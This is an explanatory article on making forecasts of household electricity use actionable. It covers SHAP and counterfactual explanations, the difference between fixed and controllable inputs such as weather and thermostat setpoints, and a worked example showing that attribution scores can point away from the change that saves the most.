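# Actionable explanations of forecasts when some inputs, such as the weather, are fixed

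## Forecasts, their inputs and the ways of explaining them

A household load forecast estimates how much electricity a home will use over a coming period, anywhere from the next hour to the next year. A model produces the forecast from inputs such as the home's past consumption, the outdoor temperature and the hour of the day. Many of these models are too complicated to interpret directly, so researchers have developed methods that explain a forecast after it is made, usually by naming the inputs that mattered most.

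An *actionable explanation* of a forecast is one from which a person can identify steps that would change the outcome. For example, a household with electric heating might be told that its electricity use will be high tomorrow "because of low outdoor temperature". Outdoor temperature is a *fixed input*, one that the household cannot change in the time available. The thermostat's setpoint, the indoor temperature it has to maintain, is for many people a *controllable input*. The household may well be able to lower the setpoint or postpone the laundry, but the explanation doesn't indicate whether either step would make a worthwhile difference. An explanation that names only fixed inputs is therefore not actionable, even if it is accurate.

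### Who uses a load forecast

Load forecasting developed in the power industry. The survey *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (2024) defines short-term forecasting as using past load to predict load from several hours to a few days ahead. Grid companies use such forecasts to plan maintenance, decide when generating units start and stop, and set prices. The survey cites 1984 figures from a British electricity company, according to which a 1% cut in forecasting error could save £10 million a year. *Electricity load forecasting* (Nti, Teimeh and colleagues, 2020) found that 80% of the forecasts it reviewed were short-term. The rest were longer-term, for purposes such as buying fuel or planning new power plants.

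A single home's load is harder to forecast than a region's. *AI-Driven Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) attributes this to irregular consumption, scarce data, privacy concerns and variable behaviour. A family's late dinner has little effect on a city's total load but may be the evening peak in that family's own forecast. Homes have also been studied less. Only eight of the 67 studies that Nti and colleagues analysed were about residential load. Bourdeau, Zhai and colleagues reported in *Modeling and forecasting building energy consumption* (2019) that 30% of the buildings in their review were residential, and half of those were either simulations or unoccupied demonstration houses.

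Electricity suppliers need forecasts both for all their customers together and for each household. Béraud, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *An Explainable Machine Learning Approach for Energy Forecasting at the Household Level*, describe the practice at papernest, the French supplier where they work. The company forecasts its customers' combined use so that it can buy power in advance. It may have to resell any excess at a loss and buy any shortfall at last-minute prices. It also forecasts each household's yearly use to set a fixed monthly instalment. When that forecast is badly wrong, the customer gets a large correcting bill, known in the trade as "bill shock".

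Because smart-meter readings are typically unavailable when someone has just moved in, papernest's household model uses housing data such as floor area, number of occupants and type of heating. The company also wants to be able to explain the instalment to the customer, so the team built a decision tree, which a person can follow branch by branch, and accepted a small loss of accuracy. On customers held back for testing, the tree's average error was 1,391 kWh a year, compared with 1,325 kWh for the best alternative.

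A demand-response controller can also use forecasts to help a user adapt consumption to changing electricity prices, for instance by lowering the thermostat in expensive hours. *Explainable Approaches for Forecasting Building Electricity Consumption* (2023) came out of the design of such a controller. Because retail prices mostly change by the hour, the user receives 24 hourly forecasts for the next calendar day.

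*HXAI* (2026) presents a system that explains consumption forecasts to the residents themselves. Each household trains its own model on readings from its appliances, and the model forecasts consumption for the next hour or day. Residents can see how much each appliance contributed to the forecast, and the detailed explanations stay in the home.

### The usual inputs

The table compares figures from two published reviews on the inputs that forecasting models use. One review is by Bourdeau and colleagues, and the other is *Building electrical energy consumption forecasting analysis using conventional and artificial intelligence methods*, by Mat Daut, Hassan and colleagues (2017). The table gives both sets of figures as *Explainable Approaches for Forecasting Building Electricity Consumption* reports them.

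| Input | Bourdeau and colleagues, 50 papers | Mat Daut and colleagues, 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 32 | 11 |
| Past consumption | 21 | 17 |
| Humidity | 19 | 8 |
| Solar radiation | 18 | 9 |
| Day of the week | 13 | no figure |
| Time of day | 12 | no figure |
| Measured occupancy | 7 | no figure |
| Assumed occupancy | 7 | no figure |
| Indoor temperature | 1 | no figure |

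Outdoor temperature appears in nearly two thirds of the models in both reviews. Indoor temperature, which a resident can usually adjust, appears in one paper out of fifty. The table has no figures for calendar data or indoor conditions in the 17 models, but both were used, though less often than the weather.

Nti and colleagues sorted the studies they reviewed into broader groups. Of the 60 studies with stated inputs, 30 relied on weather and economic data, 23 on past consumption, five on household lifestyle and two on stock indices. The groups add up to 60, so they seem to have put each study in only one group, and the figures understate how often models combine different kinds of input.

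Bourdeau and colleagues attribute the shortage of inputs about what goes on indoors largely to availability. Anyone can get weather data from public or commercial databases, and its effect on buildings is well known. Occupancy is difficult to measure, so modellers often assume a schedule or use the time of day and the day of the week instead. If people tend to cook at seven in the evening, the model captures their electricity use through the hour, which nobody can change, and an explanation of the forecast may then point to the hour instead of the cooking. Past consumption also reflects behaviour only indirectly, since it combines everything the household did last week into one number.

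Newer work on homes follows the same pattern. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) uses twenty inputs: the calendar, the weather of the preceding 24 hours, and the load one, two and three weeks earlier. *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction* (2026), on heat demand in individual homes, takes its candidate inputs from weather forecasts and calendar data, and several of its models keep only the six that correlate most strongly with demand. This is a sensible way to get an accurate forecast, particularly for homes. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025), a study of Ontario municipalities, covers only residential load because weather affects it most directly. But choosing inputs by how well they predict ignores whether anyone can change them.

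*A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) lists the main inputs of twenty load-forecasting studies, and only one study's list includes setpoints. An explanation of any of the other models could hardly recommend a lower setpoint, because the setpoint is not an input to the model.

### Attribution

Most methods for explaining a forecast belong to one of two families. An attribution scores how much each input contributed to one forecast, relative to a baseline, a reference case such as an average day. An attribution for the household above, with invented numbers, might read: "Tomorrow's forecast is 24 kWh, 6 kWh more than on an average day. Low outdoor temperature adds 5 kWh, high consumption last week adds 2 kWh, and the day of the week subtracts 1 kWh."

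The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which dates from 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a calculation from game theory, to divide the difference between the forecast and the baseline among the inputs, so that their shares add up to that difference. It works with any kind of model.

The choice of baseline affects the scores. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026), which uses SHAP to explain forecasts to grid operators, takes as its baseline 500 cases from the training data, chosen to cover the seasons and the range of temperatures. With such a mixture as the baseline, the cold makes a large contribution to the forecast for an ordinary January day, but it would make hardly any if the baseline were other January days. The paper also averages the size of each input's contributions over many forecasts, ignoring whether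 they raised or lowered the forecast. The familiar bar chart of "most important" inputs shows averages like these, which describe the model's general behaviour and may be a poor description of a particular day.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is another way to explain a single forecast. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's forecast for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only near that case, and its coefficients serve as the scores. Partial dependence, which people often use alongside these methods, gives a curve instead of a score. The analyst moves one input through its range, leaves the others as they are, and plots the average forecast. A resident could see from such a curve that consumption generally rises as the temperature drops. Because the curve averages over many days, it doesn't show how large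 the effect will be tomorrow.

Attributions describe how the model arrived at its forecast, which can differ from what a meter shows. *HXAI* gives the example of a washing machine that uses less electricity on average than the electric heating but gets a higher SHAP score during peak-price hours, because it tends to run when demand is critical. A resident could act on that, since laundry can often wait. However, the score does not include a forecast for an evening when the laundry is postponed, which the resident would need to decide whether postponing it is worth the trouble. Béraud and colleagues considered SHAP for explaining yearly estimates to a wide range of people but found the results unstable from one customer to another. Partly for this reason, they used a decision tree instead.

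### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give another output. For the cold day it might read: "If the setpoint were 19 °C instead of 21 °C, the forecast would be 21 kWh instead of 24 kWh."

Counterfactual explanations entered discussions of automated decisions largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a loan applicant was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have received the loan on £45,000. In their definition, some inputs take new values, all the others stay constant, and the model returns a different score. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the old ones. Such an explanation does not require the lender to disclose, or the applicant to know, how the model works.

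The obvious alternative to a refused loan is approval, but a load forecast is a number, so someone first has to choose a target, such as a load 10% below the forecast or an evening peak below a certain level.

The definition of a counterfactual allows changes to inputs that a person cannot control. "If tomorrow were six degrees warmer, the forecast would be 19 kWh" is as valid as the sentence about the setpoint, but the household cannot act on it. Wachter and colleagues noted that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, that several different counterfactuals may serve a person better than one, and that the choice should take account of how changeable each input is. They left the method for choosing to later work.

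They also noted that such a statement describes the model's "beliefs", which need not match the world. Their example is someone who trusts people more for being Capricorns. This person's trust does depend on the birth date, even though Capricorns are no more trustworthy than other people. Similarly, a forecast may fall by 3 kWh when the setpoint input is lowered by two degrees, while the home's electricity meter records a different saving, or none.

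### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues, writing about European data protection law, proposed three aims for explaining an automated decision to the person subject to it. The explanation can help the person understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a different result in future.

All three also apply to household forecasts. A customer may want to understand why the monthly instalment is so high. If the supplier turns out to have entered four occupants for a home with two, the customer has grounds to contest the estimate. A household that wants a lower bill next month needs to know what to change. An explanation can be useful for one of these purposes but not another. For example, "low outdoor temperature" can help a customer understand a high forecast but not reduce it. The following sections deal mainly with changing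 the outcome.

Research on energy forecasting has so far served this aim rather poorly. Arabzadeh and Frank reviewed 50 peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to 2025 that explain forecasts of load, prices or renewable generation. Most of the studies (62%) use methods applied to a finished model, chiefly SHAP. Only 23% report how much computing time the explanations take, and fewer than 15% offer evidence that the explanations are robust, meaning that they stay stable when the data shift a little. A single reviewer screened the studies, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

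The review calls work on load forecasting "user-centric", and some of it is. One system shows homeowners which appliances will account for most of their coming consumption. But the review also finds that a significant portion of the literature presents generic charts of important inputs, not designed for a particular user or decision. Its table of explanation methods for load forecasting supports this. Two of the twenty entries name homeowners or smart-home residents as users, while most of the others name model developers, analysts, grid operators and similar professionals. None lists counterfactual explanation as its method.

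Practitioners seem to want both importance scores and counterfactuals. In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2025) surveyed specialists in medicine, retail and energy, and concluded that both are critical parts of an explanation tool. Four building-energy experts and facility managers interviewed for *Explainable Approaches for Forecasting Building Electricity Consumption* had also asked for both. This evidence is thin because the groups were small, the two papers share institutions (the University of Tartu and the company Apintech), and the energy respondents were professionals, not residents. The 2023 interviews also raised the point that counterfactuals have more potential when they concern inputs the user can act on, such as indoor temperature, since a counterfactual about the weather is of indirect use at best.

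## What makes an input controllable

An input is controllable if a given person can change it directly within a given time. The same input can therefore be controllable for one person or period but not for another. For example, a landlord can insulate a roof this year, but the tenant who lives under it usually can't, and neither can do it before tomorrow evening.

Most of the theory comes from research on lending, where a refused applicant wants to know what to change. Researchers use *recourse* to mean a person's ability to change a model's output by changing inputs they control. Their definitions also work for household forecasts but mostly leave out time.

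### Three kinds of input

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines controllability mathematically. For a person with inputs *x*, the action set *A*(*x*) contains every change *a* that the person could make to reach *x* + *a*. An input is fixed if every change in the set leaves it the same. Some inputs are fixed only for certain people. Whether someone has a PhD, for example, is fixed only for people who already have one, because they can't lose it.

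The action set depends on the inputs x, so it can differ between people whose inputs differ. However, two households with identical inputs may also have different options, for instance if one rents, the other owns, and the model has no input for tenure. The action set should therefore also depend on the person p and the period T, and could be written A(x, p, T).

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) distinguishes a third group, inputs that a person cannot set directly but that change as a result of other changes. A bank balance is controllable and race is fixed, while a credit score is indirectly changeable, since it responds to salary and savings. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three groups. In its method, a credit score can change only when the inputs that cause it change.

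### Limits on a change

Some inputs can move in only one direction. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023) describes software with four settings for each input: change in either direction, increase only, decrease only, or no change. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating recommendations, treats one-way change as a special case of a permitted range.

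An input that can rise is not necessarily controllable. In one credit example, Altmeyer and colleagues required only that age should not decrease. For most of the ten applicants, the software then recommended a higher income and a higher age. Applicants get older over time, but they can't do anything to raise their age. Age is therefore a fixed input in the sense used here, and so is outdoor temperature, which will rise by itself in spring.

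Other limits restrict the values an input can take or tie inputs together. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from lending. The number of accounts has to be a whole number, nobody can be both married and single, and when an account gets two years older, so does its holder. Similarly, advice to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump while keeping electricity use the same would be almost impossible to follow. Some changes are possible only under certain conditions. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) mentions an applicant who cannot apply for credit while on a temporary visa. A tenant may likewise need the landlord's consent to install a new thermostat.

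Bounds on the inputs can determine whether a person has recourse, meaning a way to obtain the outcome they want. Ustun and colleagues proved two results for linear classifiers, models that decide by a weighted sum of the inputs. If no input has a bound and at least one is controllable, everyone has recourse. If all inputs have bounds and at least one is fixed, some people may have none. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends both results to models that predict from examples supplied along with the case. It concludes that bounds should be neither so loose that they allow unrealistic changes nor so tight that recourse wrongly appears impossible. With no lower bound on the setpoint, turning the heating off could meet almost any target for a winter day. With a bound of 20.5 °C in a home now at 21 °C, lowering the setpoint could meet hardly any.

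Ustun and colleagues prefer loose bounds because a drastic change, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million, will have a noticeably high cost. This works for an auditor checking a model, but it protects a resident less well if they receive only one recommendation without its cost.

The remaining changes can be compared by their cost, meaning how hard they are to make. Cost can depend on the direction of the change. Karimi and colleagues point out that spending $500 is easier than saving it. A very high cost effectively rules a change out, so *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) multiplies the cost of changing a fixed input by 100 million. Whether an input is fixed or just very hard to change is partly a matter of judgement.

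### Hard cases in the home

Outdoor temperature varies all day, but nobody can set it, so it is fixed for everyone. Indoor temperature is controllable only indirectly, through the thermostat setpoint, because it also depends on the weather, the insulation and other heat sources indoors. On a mild day, changing the setpoint may not change the indoor temperature. If a room would stay at 22 °C without heating, lowering the setpoint from 21 °C to 19 °C saves no energy.

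Whether past consumption is controllable depends on when the forecast is made. When the model forecasts tomorrow's load, last week's consumption is already fixed. When it makes a forecast a month from now, the preceding week's consumption will be an input that the household can still influence today, by planning its heating, cooking and laundry.

A household can choose when to run its dishwasher, but it cannot change the hour of the day. These are separate inputs, and many models contain only the hour of the day.

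An owner with enough money can add insulation within months, but a tenant needs the landlord to do it. The landlord may have little reason to if the tenant pays the electricity bill, so an explanation addressed to the person who pays the bill may reach someone who cannot add insulation.

A tariff is typically fixed until the contract comes up for renewal. Unlike the other levers, it changes the price of a kilowatt-hour, and affects consumption only if the household responds to the price. A new tariff may therefore lower the forecast bill without changing the forecast load.

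Occupancy can change too, for instance when a lodger moves out, but few people would ask a lodger to leave to save electricity. Ustun and colleagues count marital status among the inputs that a lending model should not treat as actionable, even though people marry and divorce. The number of occupants should not count as actionable either. A short absence is different, because some households might plan an evening out during an expensive peak.

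The table applies the definitions to common household inputs in typical cases. A lease, a supply contract or a shared heating system can change how an input is classified.

| Input | Who can change it | How soon | Status for tomorrow's forecast | Status for next year's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | Nobody | Never | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hour, day of the week | Nobody | Never | Fixed | Fixed |
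| Setpoint | Anyone with access to the thermostat | Minutes | Controllable | Controllable |
| Indoor temperature | Nobody directly | Hours after a new setpoint | Indirectly changeable | Indirectly changeable |
| Start time of the washing machine | Resident | Same day | Controllable | Controllable |
| Last week's consumption | Nobody directly | A week or more | Fixed | Indirectly changeable |
| Tariff | Account holder | At renewal | Fixed | Controllable |
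| Large appliances | Whoever owns them | Days to weeks | Fixed | Controllable for their owner |
| Insulation, type of heating | Owner of the building | Months | Fixed | Controllable for an owner, fixed for a tenant |
| Number of occupants | The household, at a high personal cost | Months | Fixed | Best treated as fixed |

### From a controllable input to an actionable explanation

An explanation can name a controllable input and still not be actionable. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as actionable if a reader can use it to work out what to do. "The setpoint adds 3 kWh to tomorrow's forecast" names a controllable input but gives neither a new setpoint nor the resulting forecast. The earlier counterfactual gives both, with a setpoint of 19 °C and a forecast of 21 kWh.

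The team turned its definition into seven statements for readers to rate, drawing on similar questionnaires from fields such as patient education and computer security. Among other things, readers rate whether the information is relevant to their circumstances, lets them identify at least one feasible action, and lets them break an action into steps. In trials with 165 online participants, counterfactual explanations did about as well as explicit recommendations at helping people identify a feasible action, but worse at helping them identify the steps. Participants judged invented cases and did not have to carry out any action, so the ratings measure perceived actionability.

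The trials also suggest that the reader's role matters. People who imagined themselves as loan applicants rated some types of explanation as more personally relevant than others. Those who imagined supervising an employee who might resign showed no significant difference in their ratings. The team interpreted this to mean that any change was up to the employee. A landlord who reads a forecast for a tenant's flat is in a similar position.

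### Who should do the labelling

In most studies, the method's designers decide which inputs people can change, and they disagree. Karimi and colleagues classify a credit score as something a person cannot change directly. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* classifies it as changeable because applicants can improve it by repaying debts on time. This makes the score indirectly changeable, which a list with only two categories, changeable and unchangeable, cannot represent.

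The number of changeable inputs also varies. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) allows changes to 15 inputs in the German Credit data, a standard collection of loan records, largely for consistency with an earlier study. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) allows changes to two of the 20 inputs in a credit data set, the loan's duration and its amount, because they were the only inputs besides age with continuous numerical values. Such choices are convenient for testing an algorithm but have little to do with what borrowers can do. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its limits represent an "average" individual and that real users would have to specify their own.

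*Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) classified 131 inputs from six data sets on health, education and finance. Only nine were directly changeable, 72 were indirectly changeable and 50 were fixed. About half of the inputs came from a single loan data set, so the overall proportions don't mean much, but directly changeable inputs were scarce in all six.

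The team then wrote sentence templates for each category, dividing the fixed inputs into sensitive ones, such as race, and the rest. Adapted to a household, the template for a directly changeable input would give "Reduce the setpoint from 21 °C to 19 °C", and the one for an indirectly changeable input would give "Take steps to reduce your weekly consumption to 90 kWh". For fixed inputs that are not sensitive, the template compares chances, as in "A milder day would give a better chance of low consumption". For sensitive ones, it states only that the input contributed to the outcome. In a test, 54 people rated these explanations as significantly more feasible than those from a version that treated every input as changeable, which had advised a student to change their parents' level of education.

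One participant in the finance part of the test objected to advice to switch from owning a home to renting because it would mean selling the house. Salimi and colleagues concluded that the categories depend on the user and that a working system would need to adjust them in dialogue with that user.

For a household forecast, the designer, a heating engineer and the resident would each know different limits on the inputs. The designer knows how the model encodes its inputs and can rule out impossible values. The engineer knows how low a setpoint can go before pipes might freeze. The resident may know that a baby sleeps in the coldest room, or that the lease forbids alterations. It seems sensible for the designer and the engineer to set the limits that apply to everyone, and for the resident to add personal ones.

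### When one list serves everyone

If a shared list includes insulation, tenants get advice they can't follow, but if it leaves insulation out, owners never hear about it. Kothari and colleagues recommend that an audit without personal information use only the limits that apply to everyone. Such an audit can prove that a model leaves somebody without options, since personal limits could only reduce the options further. It cannot prove that a particular person has an option, because that person's own limits might rule it out.

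Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, measured how far a shared list can overstate people's options. They distinguish hard limits, which rule out any change to an input, from soft limits, which make some changes more difficult than others. The cost of a recommendation for person u is a weighted sum over the inputs that this person can change:

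cost for u = Σ w(u, i) × cost of the change to input i

The harder a person finds it to change input i, the higher the weight w(u, i). The team proposes three ways to ask people about this difficulty. People can sort inputs into those they can and cannot change, sort them and also rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each one a difficulty score. For the experiments, however, the team generated the answers at random instead of collecting them from real people.

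The main data set, also simulated, describes loan applicants using seven inputs. The shared list treats four of them as changeable: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. Known equations link the inputs, so a higher income, for example, also raises savings. A second data set, GiveMeSomeCredit, comes from real borrowers and also has four changeable inputs.

Two methods produced the recommendations. The "oracle" uses the true equations and searches a grid of possible changes separately for each applicant. The proposed method, iCARMA, trains neural networks once and applies them to everyone. With three or four changeable inputs, iCARMA took about ten minutes for the whole population, while the oracle took more than two hours.

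A recommendation is valid if following it would get the loan approved. It is plausible if the data suggest that the applicant's new profile is at least as likely as the old one. The oracle accepts only plausible results, while iCARMA favours them but doesn't require them. The table shows the results for simulated applicants who could each change only a random subset of the four inputs.

| Inputs each applicant can change | Oracle, valid | iCARMA, valid | iCARMA, plausible |
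|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With fewer changeable inputs, the oracle more often found no acceptable recommendation. iCARMA usually still found one, but often by moving the applicant to an unusual combination of inputs. The oracle behaved similarly when the team dropped the plausibility requirement. With one changeable input, it then found a valid change for 87.6% of applicants, but only 25% of the results were plausible. On the real data, iCARMA's validity fell from 88% to 75% when the number and choice of changeable inputs varied at random. The average size of the recommended changes rose only a little, but this average excludes applicants for whom iCARMA found no valid recommendation.

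Soft limits reduced validity less. When the simulated applicants ranked all four inputs and ruled none out, the oracle still found a solution for 95.9% of them. Taking the rankings into account also lowered the share of applicants for whom iCARMA recommended changing their least preferred input, from 85% to about 3% when the weights rose evenly with the ranking.

Budde and colleagues conclude that soft limits involve milder trade-offs. That is not true of every measure, since the plausibility of iCARMA's recommendations fell to 53% with the same weights, compared with 60% under random hard limits. On the real data, 30% of applicants were still advised to change the input they had ranked last. Someone who cannot change an input, and can only express this by ranking it last, may therefore still be told to change it.

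In a further experiment, on fairness, each simulated applicant could change only two inputs. For a "privileged" group these were mostly income and savings, and for the others mostly the loan's amount and duration. The team assigned race at random, with no effect on any other input, and then put 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants in the privileged group. Cost and plausibility differed between the racial groups, and non-white women were particularly badly affected. Assuming the same options for everyone would have hidden these gaps.

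The percentages do not apply to homes, partly because the limits were invented. Also, a loan is either approved or refused, whereas a household that cannot change one input can still make some savings by changing another. But the mechanism does not depend on lending. An energy tool that lists insulation as open to everyone would appear to serve tenants as well as owners, even if the tenants cannot install it.

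Budde and colleagues recommend asking people what they cannot change before generating any advice, and perhaps refining the answers afterwards. Longer questioning takes more effort and may raise privacy concerns. Budde and colleagues assume people will answer honestly, because a false answer only gets them worse advice. But if a government offered to help households with few options, for example by paying for insulation, households would have a reason to exaggerate their limits.

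## Why the most important input is often not the one to change

Even among the inputs a household controls, the one with the highest attribution score may not be the best to change. The score is measured relative to a baseline, while the saving depends on how the forecast responds when the household changes its present plans. The two match only in special cases, and an input with a score of zero can still be worth changing.

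### Contributions and changes

Let x stand for the inputs on the day of the forecast, b for the inputs on the baseline day, and f for the model. An attribution divides this difference among the inputs:

f(x) − f(b)

If the household makes a change a, the forecast falls by:

f(x) − f(x + a)

The two differences are certain to be equal if the change turns x into b, but this is rarely possible because the baseline day usually had different weather. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, similarly distinguishes a contribution relative to a chosen reference from the effect of intervening on an input. It describes confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

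Apart from its sign, the second difference is what statisticians call the *forward marginal effect*, f(x + h) − f(x), where h is a step that the user chooses. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) present software for calculating it in *fmeffects*. They point out that Shapley values explain the level of a prediction, while the forward marginal effect gives the change in it. A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the desired prediction and finding the step that leads to it.

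*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022), which introduced the measure, recommends such differences over derivatives, which give the slope at a single point. The choice matters for decision trees like the one papernest built. A tree gives the same forecast over a range of values and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, even where a change of two degrees would alter the forecast.

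Linear models are the main exception. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from its baseline, which is also the saving from moving it back to that baseline. But an input already at its baseline has a contribution of zero, even if the household could save by moving it further.

### The Shapley calculation

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, write for an input i as:

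φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i. With a single baseline day, v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S have their forecast-day values and all others have their baseline values. The second bracket is the effect of switching input i to its forecast-day value after the inputs in S have switched. If the inputs switch one at a time, the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i. The sum is therefore the average effect of switching i over all orders.

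*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the main theoretical reason for using this formula: it is the only way of dividing up a prediction that satisfies certain consistency conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the whole difference. An exact calculation for d inputs has to consider 2^d groups of inputs, which is more than a million for a forecast with twenty inputs, so SHAP software usually estimates the result or takes shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

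A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose that a home's heating uses:

0.125 × hours of heating × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature) kWh

The thermostat keeps the home at the setpoint during those hours. The numbers are invented.

| | Hours | Setpoint | Outdoor temperature | Heating use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline day | 16 | 21 °C | 8 °C | 26 kWh |
| Forecast day | 18 | 21 °C | −1 °C | 49.5 kWh |

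The forecast is 23.5 kWh above the baseline. The setpoint is the same on both days, so its contribution is zero whatever order the inputs are switched in. The contributions of the other two inputs depend on which one is switched first.

| Order | Weather adds | Hours add |
|---|---|---|
| Weather first | 44 − 26 = 18 kWh | 49.5 − 44 = 5.5 kWh |
| Hours first | 49.5 − 29.25 = 20.25 kWh | 29.25 − 26 = 3.25 kWh |
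| Average | 19.125 kWh | 4.375 kWh |

The explanation would attribute about four fifths of the extra consumption to cold weather, the rest to longer heating, and none to the setpoint. This is correct, but if the household heats for two fewer hours, consumption falls to 44 kWh, a saving of 5.5 kWh. If it keeps the 18 hours but lowers the setpoint to 19 °C, consumption falls to 45 kWh, a saving of 4.5 kWh.

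Shortening the heating time saves more than the contribution of the hours because that contribution is partly calculated from the mild baseline day. An hour of heating takes 1.625 kWh on the baseline day and 2.75 kWh on the forecast day. The two extra hours alone would have added 3.25 kWh to the baseline, and the cold alone would have added 18 kWh. The remaining 2.25 kWh arises only because the extra hours fall on a cold day, and the Shapley value splits it equally between weather and hours. A household that cuts the two hours saves the full 2.25 kWh in addition to the 3.25 kWh.

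The setpoint has a contribution of zero because it was the same on both days, but on the forecast day each degree still changes the forecast by 2.25 kWh. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) reports a similar case in insurance pricing, where SHAP scores did not reveal that a policyholder could reduce the predicted loss.

A household can therefore save energy that the explanation attributes to the weather. Of the 5.5 kWh saved by shorter heating, 1.125 kWh came from the weather's share. If the household both shortens the heating and lowers the setpoint, it saves 9.5 kWh, more than twice the 4.375 kWh attributed to controllable inputs. This total is slightly less than the sum of the separate savings because each hour of heating uses less energy at a lower setpoint. The household does not have to consume the 19.125 kWh attributed to the weather. If the heating stayed off all day, the formula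 would still attribute 9 kWh to the weather and offset it with −35 kWh from the hours.

### Choosing another baseline

One remedy is to compare the forecast with a day that had the same weather. Suppose the baseline day has 16 hours of heating, a setpoint of 21 °C and an outdoor temperature of −1 °C, and so uses 44 kWh. The weather now contributes nothing and the hours contribute 5.5 kWh, which is exactly the saving from returning to 16 hours. This explanation is better for a household that wants to know what it is doing differently from usual. But the setpoint still contributes nothing, because it is 21 °C on both days.

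The setpoint receives a contribution only if the baseline has a different setpoint. With 16 hours at 19 °C in the same weather, the baseline is 40 kWh. The hours then contribute 5.25 kWh and the setpoint 4.25 kWh, for a total of 9.5 kWh, which is what the household would save by taking both steps. The attribution matches the effect of the action only because someone chose the action first and used its result as the baseline. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this use of the Shapley value. It starts from a counterfactual and divides the improvement among the inputs that changed, including the part that comes from their interaction. Once a household has a plan, it can use such a division to decide which parts are worth keeping.

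SHAP software usually averages over many reference cases, so it needs a way to fill in the inputs that have not yet switched. According to Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a single fixed baseline is quick to compute but makes the scores highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Another option is to draw the missing values from the data at random, which can produce combinations that never occur. A third is to draw them only from cases that resemble the known inputs. If a home's heating tends to run longer on cold days, this last method would fill in long heating hours whenever cold weather was among the known inputs, and would then attribute part of the effect of the hours to the weather.

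In the same study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with different versions of the Shapley value or with no explanation. No version made their decisions more accurate, although explanations consistently made the participants more confident. They were judging cases rather than planning changes, so the result doesn't show how well households would plan changes with these explanations. But it suggests that choosing a better version of the Shapley value may not be enough to improve decisions.

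Researchers disagree about how much the reference data matter in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that repeated runs with different reference data can give different explanations of the same prediction. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tested this on time series by varying the reference data ten times for the same case. Scores from KernelSHAP, a widely used general version of SHAP, changed the most, while those from the paper's own method were much more stable. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice hardly matters as long as the reference data have the same distribution as the training data, and that skewed data cause the problems.

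Both positions can be right about stability, but a stable comparison with typical days still explains why this day is unusual. By *RelShap*'s standard, a baseline of only cold days would be skewed, yet in the example it gives the household a more useful answer.

### Whether a score shows which way to move

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many models a score on its own doesn't even show whether to raise or lower an input. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The first is that the contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline. The second is that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

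The theorem also assumes a flexible type of model, such as a neural network of reasonable size. For any score, one can then build three models that all give an input that score, but whose predictions respond differently as the input increases from its present value: one rises, one falls and one stays level. This is possible because the score depends partly on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from the present value, while the effect of a small change depends on how it behaves close to the present value. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of predicting that effect better than by guessing at random.

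This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. But the team also found that, for a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks trained on standard data sets, SHAP was little better than guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. LIME and methods based on slopes did better on some simple tables of data but not on images.

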